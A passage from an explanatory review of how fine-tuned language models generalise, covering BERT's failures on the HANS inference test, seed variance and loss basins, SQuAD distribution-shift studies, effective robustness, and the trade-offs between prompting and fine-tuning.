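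These scores might reflect memorised templates, so the researchers ran five more experiments. In each, they left six of the 30 categories out of the added data and tested the models on those six. BERT's results varied enormously:

| Category left out of the added data | Correct label | BERT trained on MNLI only | BERT with the other categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
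| Relative clause on the subject | Non-entailment | 1% | 93% |
| Adverbs such as "probably" | Non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| Passive, nouns in the wrong roles | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| Passive, nouns in the right roles | Entailment | 100% | 0% |
| Subject and verb taken from a relative clause | Entailment | 98% | 20% |

BERT learned from other constructions that "The senators mentioned the artist" does not entail "The artist mentioned the senators". The added data contained no pairs of this kind, so BERT had generalized. But its accuracy on passive premises that do entail their hypotheses fell from 100% to zero. The added data still contained passives with the non-entailment label, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT learned to label every pair with a passive premise as non-entailment.

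They also tried a separate set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, with different vocabulary and often absurd sentences. The added training raised BERT's accuracy on the short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on the long ones only from 26% to 33%. The gain on long pairs may have been smaller because most HANS sentences are short.

### Data or architecture

McCoy and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the training data. BERT evidently could represent the grammar, because it passed once it had seen relevant examples. Earlier work had also found that pretrained BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. On this view, BERT had the grammatical information it needed, but training on MNLI had not taught it to use that information for inference.

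Architecture also affected the results. SPINN did better than ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs, although all three had the same training data. MNLI must therefore contain some evidence against the heuristics, which SPINN, being built around parse trees, was better able to use. A model that ignores word order could not tell "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor", however much data it was trained on.

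The retraining shows that better data is enough to fix most of the problem for BERT, but not whether a different model could learn more from the original MNLI data. A later result suggests that one could. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports that RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but more pretraining, does much better on the misleading overlap pairs after fine-tuning on the same MNLI data. Pretraining is therefore a third factor, alongside the fine-tuning data and the architecture.

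### One hundred runs of the same model

Each BERT figure above comes from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting values of the classification head and the order of the training examples.

All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set. They also made similar mistakes, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. There were 6,526 pairs that every run got right and 526 that every run got wrong, which together make up 72% of the set.

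On HANS, the results for the misleading overlap pairs were all over the place:

| Type of non-entailed overlap pair | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All five | 5% | 55% | 28% |

Accuracy on the swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs, though these pairs are about the easiest in HANS. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy varied less in the other misleading categories but was low in every run, ranging from 1% to 14% on subsequence pairs and from 3% to 24% on constituent pairs.

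The first study's 16% for BERT on overlap pairs was thus somewhat unlucky, since the mean across the 100 runs was 28%. Its main conclusion still holds, because even the best run was barely above chance. Its finer comparisons are less reliable, because a ten-point gap between two models on these pairs could easily come from the random seed. Researchers need several runs of each model before attributing such a gap to the architecture.

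An MNLI score would not help a team choose between fine-tuning runs of BERT. Two runs could produce models that score within a few tenths of a point of each other on the test set, even if one always missed a swap of subject and object and the other usually caught it.

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the loss has many low points (local minima) that fit the training data about equally well, so small random differences determine where a run ends up. As remedies, they propose models with stronger built-in preferences among the possible rules, or training data that covers more constructions. They also point out that people learning the same language end up with similar rules despite hearing very different sentences as children.

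### Two regions of the loss surface

Juneja and colleagues tested the idea about minima on the same 100 models. Imagine the loss as the height of a landscape in which every point is one setting of all the weights. Training moves downhill, and each finished run sits at a low point. To see whether two runs sit in the same valley, take their weights θ_A and θ_B and compute the loss along the straight line between them:

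$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If the loss stays low all the way, the two runs share a valley, or basin. If it rises in the middle, a ridge separates them. The height of the ridge is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \sup_{\alpha}\Big[L(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\Big]$$

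Juneja and colleagues measured the distance between two models by the highest ridge on any stretch of the line between them, and then sorted the models into two groups by distance. They used only the loss on MNLI and no data from HANS, but the groups still scored differently on HANS. The 12 models in the smaller group averaged 9.6% on the misleading overlap pairs, compared with 30.1% for the larger group. On MNLI, the smaller group averaged 83.9% and the larger group 84.4%.

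The smaller group behaved much like models that see only an unordered set of words. The larger group used more of the grammar, which led to different mistakes. Its models tended to do worse on the constituent pairs, where the misleading hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, because a model has to recognise clauses before it can wrongly assume that every clause is true. The larger group had not found the correct rule either, and its 30.1% is still well below chance.

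More training would probably not have moved the models from one group to the other. Juneja and colleagues tracked a similar split during training on another task, spotting duplicate questions. Models near the boundary sometimes moved into the larger group, but those near the centre of either group became more firmly settled in it.

The ridge separates the two valleys only along the straight line between them. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between the groups along which the MNLI loss stayed almost constant. Models partway along those paths did badly on the overlap pairs, so many bad solutions fit MNLI as well as the better ones do. RoBERTa showed no clear groups, so the two valleys may be a feature of BERT and its shorter pretraining. The more general finding is that models can follow very different rules and reach nearly the same loss.

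Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where in the network the two kinds of run diverge. They took the ten best and ten worst runs on the overlap pairs and joined the early layers of one run to the later layers of another. Hybrids joined in the first three quarters of the network lost almost no accuracy on MNLI. Hybrids joined later lost considerable accuracy if they combined a good run with a bad one, but not if they combined two similar runs. The good and bad runs therefore seem to compute similar features through most of the network and to differ mainly in how the last layers use them. This fits the view that BERT had the grammatical information but only sometimes learned to use it during fine-tuning.

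### Larger and prompted models

HANS has since become one of several standard tests of generalisation in inference models, and BERT still fails it after ordinary fine-tuning. In *UNMASK* (2026), the smaller BERT fine-tuned this way scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS, with 9.5% on the misleading overlap pairs. The paper's method searches the training data for shortcuts and reduces the model's reliance on them. It raised accuracy on the overlap pairs to 54.3% and lowered MNLI accuracy by about one point, but the overlap result varied by about 19 points either way across three runs.

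A test on a different task suggests that unreliable cues can also mislead larger, newer models after fine-tuning. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses for invented patients. Llama 3.1 8B is an open model from Meta, more than 20 times the size of the larger BERT. Some training cases included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time. On new cases, the model scored 65.8% without a suggestion and 37.0% when the same cases included a misleading one. Fine-tuning may not account for the whole drop, since a model might follow suggestions even without it.

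Prompted models, which are not fine-tuned on MNLI for the test, score well above fine-tuned BERT on HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o instructions but no solved examples, and it scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. They also cite an earlier result of 75% on HANS for GPT-3.5.

| Model or people | Method | HANS overall | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
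| BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | Fine-tuned | 55% | 97% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 (cited by Min and colleagues) | Prompted | 75% | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-4o (Min and colleagues) | Prompted | 82% | Not given | Not given |
| Crowdworkers (McCoy and colleagues) | Brief instructions | 76% | 75% | 77% |
| Linguists (McCoy and colleagues) | Expert judgement | 97% | Not given | Not given |

GPT-4o's score lies between those of the crowdworkers and the linguists. The prompted models are much larger than BERT and had different pretraining, so the table cannot show how much of the gain comes from prompting. HANS has also been public since 2019, so some of its pairs may have been in the newer models' pretraining data.

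In another experiment, Min and colleagues added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning, written out as text, to GPT-4o's prompt. GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording and led GPT-4o to reject more hypotheses of every kind. This helps on HANS, where the typical error is to accept too many hypotheses, so the higher overall HANS score did not come from a better grasp of the sentences.

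Related evidence suggests that reasoning before answering helps with this sort of problem. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests models on nested sentences that describe either plausible or implausible events. A model that relies on what usually happens instead of the grammar will do worse on the implausible ones. On easy questions about the most complex sentences, a Claude model that answered directly scored 80.9% when the events were plausible and 43.0% when they were not. With reasoning switched on, it scored about 95% and 92%.

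Hard questions about the same sentences remained difficult, although reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on the plausible sentences from 18.0% to 58.8%. For models from Google and DeepSeek, reasoning helped more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, so it does not reliably reduce dependence on plausibility.

### Old failures cited against new models

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects that researchers cite findings of this sort about old models as limits of language models in general. The main example is a 2017 study in which Jia and Liang altered reading-comprehension passages to fool models but not people. The best system in that study scored 39 out of 100 on one version of the altered test. By 2019 a pretrained model scored 69, yet papers from 2020, including the Linzen paper discussed earlier, still cited the study as evidence about current systems.

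Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained models, all from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. A reader of that literature would compare the successes of the newest models with the failures of models about three years older. Bowman argues that such errors make researchers less credible when they warn about real harms, and leave people unprepared for more capable systems.

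Anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether the best current models are significantly more capable, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

The original HANS paper follows this rule well, because it tested a model that was then among the best available and openly explained how the test worked. GPT-4o scores 82%, so citing BERT's 12% today as a limit of language models would be a clear case of what Bowman describes. Citing GPT-4o's remaining errors as such a limit would be another, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models are much more capable.

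The objection is weaker against claims about fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B is far newer than BERT, but in the test by Gao and colleagues, misleading suggestions still lowered its score by about 29 points after fine-tuning. People also continue to fine-tune small models because they are cheap to run, so BERT's failures are still relevant to them. A better model also doesn't make a shortcut easier to detect with test data from the same source as the training data.

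Bowman's question about trick tests points to a limit on what the HANS scores mean. Half the pairs in HANS contradict the heuristics, far more than in MNLI, so BERT's 12% doesn't show how often it would go wrong on ordinary text. Bowman is harsher on test sets built from examples that a particular model got wrong, where the selection can push the score to zero, so its absolute value means nothing. That criticism doesn't apply to HANS, because McCoy and colleagues based the templates on a prediction about which rules models would learn and kept the pairs that models got right.

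## Reading comprehension: models and people on the same new texts

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, measured how much accuracy fine-tuned reading comprehension models lose on ordinary text, which HANS does not measure. They collected new questions about newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and gave them to people and to models trained on questions about Wikipedia. The models lost an average of up to 17 points, while the people lost at most three. Two of the four researchers later used the same approach in *Accuracy on the Line*.

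### SQuAD and its two scores

The models came from the leaderboard of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers. They collected 107,785 questions, each answered by a span, which is an unbroken run of words from the paragraph. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

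At least two more workers answered each question in the development and test sets, so those questions have three or more reference answers. A model scores an exact match if its answer is the same as any reference, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". The other measure, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. If *P* is the share of the model's words that are in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer, then

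$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a model answers "monsoon trough". Both words are in the reference, so precision (*P*) is 1. Scoring ignores "the", which leaves four words in the reference. The model gave two of them, so recall (*R*) is ½. The F1 score is therefore 67 out of 100, and the exact-match score is zero. When there are several references, the answer gets its highest score against any of them.

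### How people scored

Rajpurkar and colleagues estimated human performance from the answers they already had, treating the second worker's answer to each question as the human prediction and the remaining answers as the references. On the first version of the test set, people scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1. On SQuAD 1.1, the version most researchers used, the human scores are 82.3 and 91.2. Most of the mismatches came from optional extra words, as in the real monsoon example.

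This method tends to understate what people can do, partly because the person has one fewer reference to match than a model. Suppose the first and third of three workers answer "monsoon trough" and the second answers "movement of the monsoon trough". A model that gives the longer answer gets an exact match, because the second worker's answer is one of its references. The second worker gets no exact match for the same answer, because only the two shorter answers remain as references.

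A worker's single answer may also contain a careless mistake, and the instructions recommended spending 24 seconds on each question. Nobody told the workers how much detail the reference answers usually included, but a fine-tuned model can learn this from 87,599 training examples.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, acknowledged that the earlier method probably underestimated people. They built SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer, so the right response is to abstain. They collected an average of 4.8 human answers per question and took the majority vote. People scored 86.9 on exact match and 89.5 on F1. Comparing these scores with those from SQuAD 1.1 doesn't measure the effect of voting, because about half of the questions in the new test set have no answer.

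Estimates of human performance on SQuAD depend heavily on the method. *NewsQA* (2016) used a different procedure and reports a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD, about ten points below SQuAD's own figure of 90.5. Models eventually passed the official human scores on both versions of SQuAD. Tedeschi and colleagues put the best systems 8.3 exact-match points above people on SQuAD 1.1 and 4.1 points above them on SQuAD 2.0. The lead is larger on SQuAD 1.1, which has the weaker human estimate, though the tasks also differ.

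### SQuAD models on other datasets

Testing a SQuAD model on other question-answering datasets can help show whether it has learned to answer questions in general. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the smaller BERT on SQuAD and tested it on four other question-answering datasets. They also trained BERT on all five datasets together, along with two inference datasets.

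| Test data | Kind of question | F1 after training on SQuAD only | F1 after training on all the datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Written while reading a paragraph | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia, with supporting text found afterwards | 35.6 | 72.5 |
| QuAC | From a dialogue between a student and a teacher | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| QA-SRL | About the roles around a verb in one sentence | 77.5 | 85.0 |
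| QA-ZRE | About factual relations | 55.3 | 88.2 |

Yogatama and colleagues conclude that there is a substantial gap between learning a task and learning a dataset. The last column suggests that this gap varies a lot. Training on TriviaQA and the other datasets raised BERT's TriviaQA score by 37 points, so BERT could learn much that the SQuAD-only model had missed. The gain on QuAC was less than four points. Most of the 30-point fall from SQuAD to QuAC may therefore reflect harder questions or less consistent answers, which would lower the score of any model of this kind.

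These datasets differ from SQuAD in the text, the kind of question and the way people wrote the questions, so the experiment cannot show which difference lowered BERT's scores. It also has no human scores on the same questions, so it cannot show how much human scores would have dropped on each dataset.

### Four new test sets and a better human baseline

Miller and colleagues tried to change only the source of the text. They obtained the original SQuAD code and built four new test sets, keeping the same interface, instructions, worker qualifications, time limits, passage lengths and pay, adjusted for inflation. For the first set, they drew 48 new articles from SQuAD's list of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and used the text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. The other sets used *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen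 products.

They then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard without modifying them. The models ranged from systems built in 2016 to BERT and XLNet, a newer pretrained network that was then the best on SQuAD.

For the human baseline, three of the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from the original development set. Each had first answered 500 practice questions from the training data and checked their answers against the reference answers, which gave them some of the models' exposure to SQuAD's conventions.

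| New test set | Articles, posts or reviews | Questions | Average model drop, F1 | Average model drop, exact match | Human drop, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 48 | 7,938 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 797 | 10,065 | 3.8 | 5.75 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 1,969 | 9,803 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 1,909 | 9,885 | 17.4 | 24.8 | 3.0 |

The averages include many old, weak models, which generally lost more on Reddit and Amazon. It is fairer to compare people with models that had similar scores on SQuAD:

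| F1 score | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| BERT, larger version | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF, an older network | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |

XLNet and the practised readers had the same SQuAD score, almost four points above the official human score of 91.2. On Amazon reviews, the readers lost 3.0 points, while XLNet-123, another system based on the same network, lost 9.2. That gap is clear, but much smaller than the gap between the readers' loss and the models' average loss of 17.4.

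XLNet's drop on the *New York Times* set is an anomaly. Its F1 score fell by almost 11 points and its exact-match score by about 40. Miller and colleagues tried standardising unusual characters, but this did not fix the problem. XLNet-123 lost only about two F1 points on the same set, so the cause was probably specific to that one XLNet submission.

The human figures come from three people who designed the study, so they do not describe typical readers. They are also noisy. The average drop on the *New York Times* set was 0.1 points, but one person scored 1.4 points higher than on SQuAD and another scored 1.9 points lower. On the Reddit and Amazon sets, though, all three people scored at least 91, and no model reached 89.

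Testing people and models on the same questions matters because a new text can be harder for everyone. BERT scored 80.8 on Amazon, which is 11.3 points below the human score on Amazon and 14.3 points below the human score on SQuAD. Using the SQuAD human score for comparison would have overstated BERT's shortfall by three points. On the new Wikipedia set, people and XLNet both lost 2.7 points. Without the human scores, XLNet's drop could have looked like a weakness of the model.

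The models tested date from 2020 or earlier, so these results do not show how current models would compare with people. As with HANS, newer models may have seen some of the questions during pretraining.

### Overfitting to the test or sensitivity to the source

A model can lose accuracy on new questions even when they come from the same source as the original test. Researchers had spent years submitting models to one SQuAD test set and building on those that did well. Their choices could have favoured models that happened to suit those 9,533 questions. This effect, called adaptive overfitting, would make SQuAD scores overestimate accuracy even on new questions about Wikipedia articles.

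Miller and colleagues separate this from the effect of a new source by splitting the change in score into three parts. Let *S* be the original test set and *D* the process that produced it, let *S′* and *D′* be the new ones, and let *A* be a model's average score:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

The first difference on the right is the overfitting to the old test set, the second is the effect of the change in distribution, and the third is due to chance in drawing the new questions. With thousands of new questions, the third difference is small, about 0.6 F1 points either way on the new Wikipedia set.

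The new test set comes from the same source as the original, so a large drop in scores on it would suggest overfitting. Scores on the original set predicted scores on the new one almost perfectly along a straight line (*R*² = 0.99), and XLNet came first on both. These results don't fit the pattern expected from overfitting, in which the scores of the newest and highest-scoring models should have dropped the most and progress on the new questions should have levelled off.

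The slope of the line was 0.92, so better models lost slightly more. BiDAF lost 0.7 points and XLNet lost 2.7. Noisier questions are a more likely cause than mild overfitting, because people also lost 2.7 points, and no one had selected them for their scores on the old test. When the researchers removed faulty questions and answers by hand, the models gained an average of 0.86 points on the new Wikipedia set.

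Overfitting therefore cannot explain the much larger drops on Reddit and Amazon. Neither can the method of collecting questions, since it was the same for the new Wikipedia set. That leaves the change of source, but Miller and colleagues could not identify what about the new texts caused the drops.

The researchers first checked whether the new sets had more of the kinds of answer that models often get wrong. They took each model's SQuAD score for each kind, such as dates or people's names, and reweighted these scores by how common each kind was on Reddit. This predicted a drop of two or three points, but the actual drop was 14.0. Differences in sentence structure predicted a drop of 1.9 points. Questions that required world knowledge to match their wording to the passage made up 8% of a SQuAD sample and 20% of a Reddit one, but reweighting by the kind of reasoning predicted almost no drop.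 The mix of questions was therefore not the main cause, and the models must have been less accurate on Reddit within these categories.

### Effective robustness

The size of a drop is an awkward way to compare models that start from different scores. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second loses 14 points instead of five, but it is still more accurate on the new data.

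Taori and colleagues therefore compare a model's accuracy on the new data with what its original accuracy would predict. Let acc₁ be the accuracy on the original test and acc₂ the accuracy on the new one. Let *β*(*x*) be the new accuracy expected of an ordinary model that scores *x* on the original test. The effective robustness of model *f* is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

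The function *β* comes from a line fitted to ordinary models, so a model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. Five of the SQuAD models are enough to show how the fit works for Reddit:

| Model | SQuAD F1 (*x*) | Reddit F1 (*y*) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | 92.7 | 81.2 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| ReasoNet | 79.4 | 62.5 |
| OTF dict+spelling | 73.1 | 53.8 |
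| UQA | 64.0 | 48.2 |
| Mean | 79.0 | 63.7 |

The least-squares slope is

$$\frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2} = \frac{591.6}{495.3} \approx 1.19$$

which gives the line *β*(*x*) = 63.7 + 1.19(*x* − 79.0). Miller and colleagues also found a slope of 1.19 on Reddit with their full set of models. The line predicts a Reddit score for anyone whose SQuAD score is known:

| | SQuAD F1 | Predicted Reddit F1 | Actual Reddit F1 | Effective robustness |
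|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 82.9 | 92.2 | +9.3 |
| Delphi | 94.7 | 82.4 | 88.0 | +5.6 |
| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 82.3 | 85.4 | +3.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 82.9 | 79.0 | −3.9 |

These values depend on the shape of the line, which here extends beyond its highest data point. A straight line also does not account for the maximum score of 100. Miller and colleagues got a better fit on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100. On that scale, the line fitted to the same five models predicts a Reddit score of about 86 for people, so human effective robustness falls to about six points. Delphi's falls to about three, and SpanBERT's almost disappears. The human advantage is large on either scale, but a top model's advantage of a few points could come from the choice of scale.

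Delphi differed from the other models because its developers had trained it on five question-answering datasets besides SQuAD. The more varied training data probably helped, but many of the models that Miller and colleagues tested with the same kind of extra training stayed close to the line.

SQuAD scores explained 73% of the variation between models on the passages that Jia and Liang altered in 2017 to fool them, compared with 89–99% on the four new sets. Results on text designed to mislead may therefore be a poor guide to results on ordinary text from a new source.

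### Which question-answering models were more robust

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues measured effective robustness for more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion weights in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022). They used SQuAD as the original test and 15 other datasets as the new tests, including the four from Miller and colleagues. They fitted the line to models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, with a new output layer that picks the first and last words of the answer.

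| What the researchers varied | Was there any effective robustness? |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the network | No |
| Number of weights, in BERT and GPT-2 | No clear relation |
| Training only a small set of weights | No |
| Training methods designed for robustness | No |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples, with a new output layer | Little or none |
| Pattern-based fine-tuning on a few examples | Yes |
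| Prompting, with or without solved examples | Yes |

Pattern-based fine-tuning phrases the task as text for the model to complete, so the model keeps its original output layer. It did better than ordinary fine-tuning when both used only a few examples, so the small amount of training data cannot be the whole explanation. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that keeping the original layer preserves some of the robustness the model had before fine-tuning.

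A model can have higher effective robustness than another without being more accurate on new data. The best fully fine-tuned model and the best model prompted with solved examples had similar average scores on the 15 new datasets, but the fine-tuned model scored over ten points higher on SQuAD. The prompted model was more robust because its score dropped less from SQuAD to the new datasets.

The pattern also varied between datasets. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, prompting helped only with two larger models. On the new Wikipedia set, all the models scored nearly as well as on SQuAD, so no method could help much.

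Most of the results come from one training run per model. However, Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa repeatedly with different random seeds and found that its average robustness changed little. BERT's results on HANS varied widely between runs. The two findings may differ because an average over 15 broad datasets hides differences on particular constructions.

They also used pattern-based fine-tuning to train several GPT models on different numbers of examples. As the number rose from 16 to 1,024, the models' SQuAD scores improved but their effective robustness fell. The extra examples helped less on other datasets than on SQuAD, which suggests that part of what the models learned was specific to SQuAD.

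## Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Extra training on SQuAD made models more accurate on SQuAD but less robust than their scores would predict, so fine-tuning itself may cause some of the failures on new data. The best-known argument for prompting instead of fine-tuning is in the 2020 paper on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. Later experiments support parts of that argument, though several early comparisons were between a very large prompted model and a small fine-tuned one.

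### The argument in the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues wanted models that could do without a training set for each task. Part of their reason was practical, since it is difficult to collect thousands of labelled examples for every new task. The rest was an argument about what the scores of fine-tuned models mean, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The potential to exploit spurious correlations grows with the expressiveness of the model and the narrowness of its training data.
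2. The usual recipe combines the two, because researchers make models large so that they can absorb pretraining and then fine-tune them on very narrow data.
3. The resulting model can be too specific to its training distribution and generalise poorly outside it.
4. A score that is nominally at the human level may therefore exaggerate the model's ability at the underlying task.
5. People can do most language tasks after a brief instruction or a few examples, so comparing them with a fine-tuned model may also be unfair.

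For the third step, the paper cites HANS and the experiments in which Yogatama and colleagues tested a SQuAD model on other datasets. For the fourth, it cites the word cues found by Gururangan and colleagues and by Niven and Kao. These studies are good evidence about models of BERT's generation, but they provide little evidence about the first step because none of them set out to compare small models with large ones. On size, Brown and colleagues rely on a separate finding that larger models do not necessarily generalise better.

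Brown and colleagues distinguish fine-tuning from three kinds of prompting. Few-shot prompting supplies as many solved examples as fit in the input, usually 10 to 100, one-shot prompting supplies one, and zero-shot prompting supplies only an instruction. They consider one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, the fairest comparison with people, because crowd workers often get an instruction and a single example. Zero-shot can be unfairly hard because an instruction alone may be ambiguous. For example, even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200 metres would not know which columns to include.

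GPT-3's scores rose with the number of examples in its prompt. On TriviaQA, it answered 64.3% of the questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score was the best at the time for any system, including fine-tuned ones, that answered without looking up information. On other tasks, such as ANLI, GPT-3 did poorly even with several examples.

Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, so their results cannot show whether fine-tuning would have made it less robust. Testing that requires comparing a fine-tuned version of a model with a prompted version of the same model.

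### Model size and robustness

The finding about size comes from Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They trained models on text from one source and tested them on the same task with text from another, using seven datasets. The models ranged from simple word-count models to RoBERTa. The table gives some of their results for the two sizes of BERT, one about three times as large as the other.

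| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Smaller BERT: same source | Smaller BERT: new source | Larger BERT: same source | Larger BERT: new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | Photo captions | Video captions | 91.8 | 89.5 | 92.8 | 90.5 |
| Sentence similarity | News headlines | News paraphrases | 87.0 | 69.9 | 88.3 | 63.6 |
| Reading comprehension | CNN | *Daily Mail* | 53.2 | 46.7 | 67.2 | 59.8 |
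| Film reviews | Short expert reviews | Long amateur reviews | 91.9 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| Inference | Telephone calls | Letters | 81.4 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

The similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. The larger BERT's scores dropped at least about as much as the smaller one's in every row, and much more on the news paraphrases. But the larger model still scored higher on the new source in four of the five rows. These results show that a larger model does not close the gap between familiar and new data, but not that it exploits more shortcuts, which the first step of the GPT-3 argument assumes.

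The main finding of Hendrycks and colleagues was more favourable to fine-tuned models, because pretrained models usually lost much less accuracy than earlier ones. When the test moved from photo captions to video captions, an older recurrent network's score fell from 75.7 to 38.3, while RoBERTa's went from 94.2 to 94.3. The researchers suggest that varied pretraining text helped, and RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more varied text than BERT, was generally more robust. The amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT's pretraining used about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while one of the older sets of word representations came from 840 billion.

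The advantage of pretraining may not extend to noisy data. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models and found that the pretrained ones were less robust than older types when part of the dataset was noisy.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning can also hurt performance outside the training distribution when the training data contains no shortcut. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only the classification head. To explain the worse performance, they started with a network simple enough to analyse.

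The network has two layers. A matrix *B*, which comes from pretraining, turns an input *x* into a few features, and a head *v* gives each feature a weight. The output is $f(x) = v^{\top}Bx$. Let the rows of *X* be the training inputs and *Y* the correct outputs. The squared loss and its gradient with respect to *B* are

$$L(v,B) = \lVert XB^{\top}v - Y\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^{\top}v - Y)^{\top}X$$

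If a direction *u* is at right angles to every training input, then $Xu = 0$. The gradient multiplied by *u* is then also zero, so training never changes $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data but not the features in the other directions, even though the same head is used for both. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose that the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$ and that pretraining has found the ideal feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The ideal head is then $v = 1$. The only training input is (1, 0), and its correct output is 1. The network's output for this input is $vb_1$, so training changes $v$ and $b_1$ but not $b_2$.

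Two conditions determine where training ends. Training stops when $vb_1 = 1$, because the loss is then zero. With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ also keeps its starting value, because each step changes $v$ in proportion to $b_1$ and $b_1$ in proportion to $v$.

| Starting head | Final *v* | Final *b*₁ | Final *b*₂ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
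| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct output is 1 in both of the last two columns. All three networks fit the training data perfectly, but the first two are off by 21% and 82% on the new input. They began with the wrong head, and fine-tuning corrected part of the error by changing $b_1$ when it should have changed only $v$. The network in the last row began with the right head, so there was no error to correct and fine-tuning left the feature unchanged.

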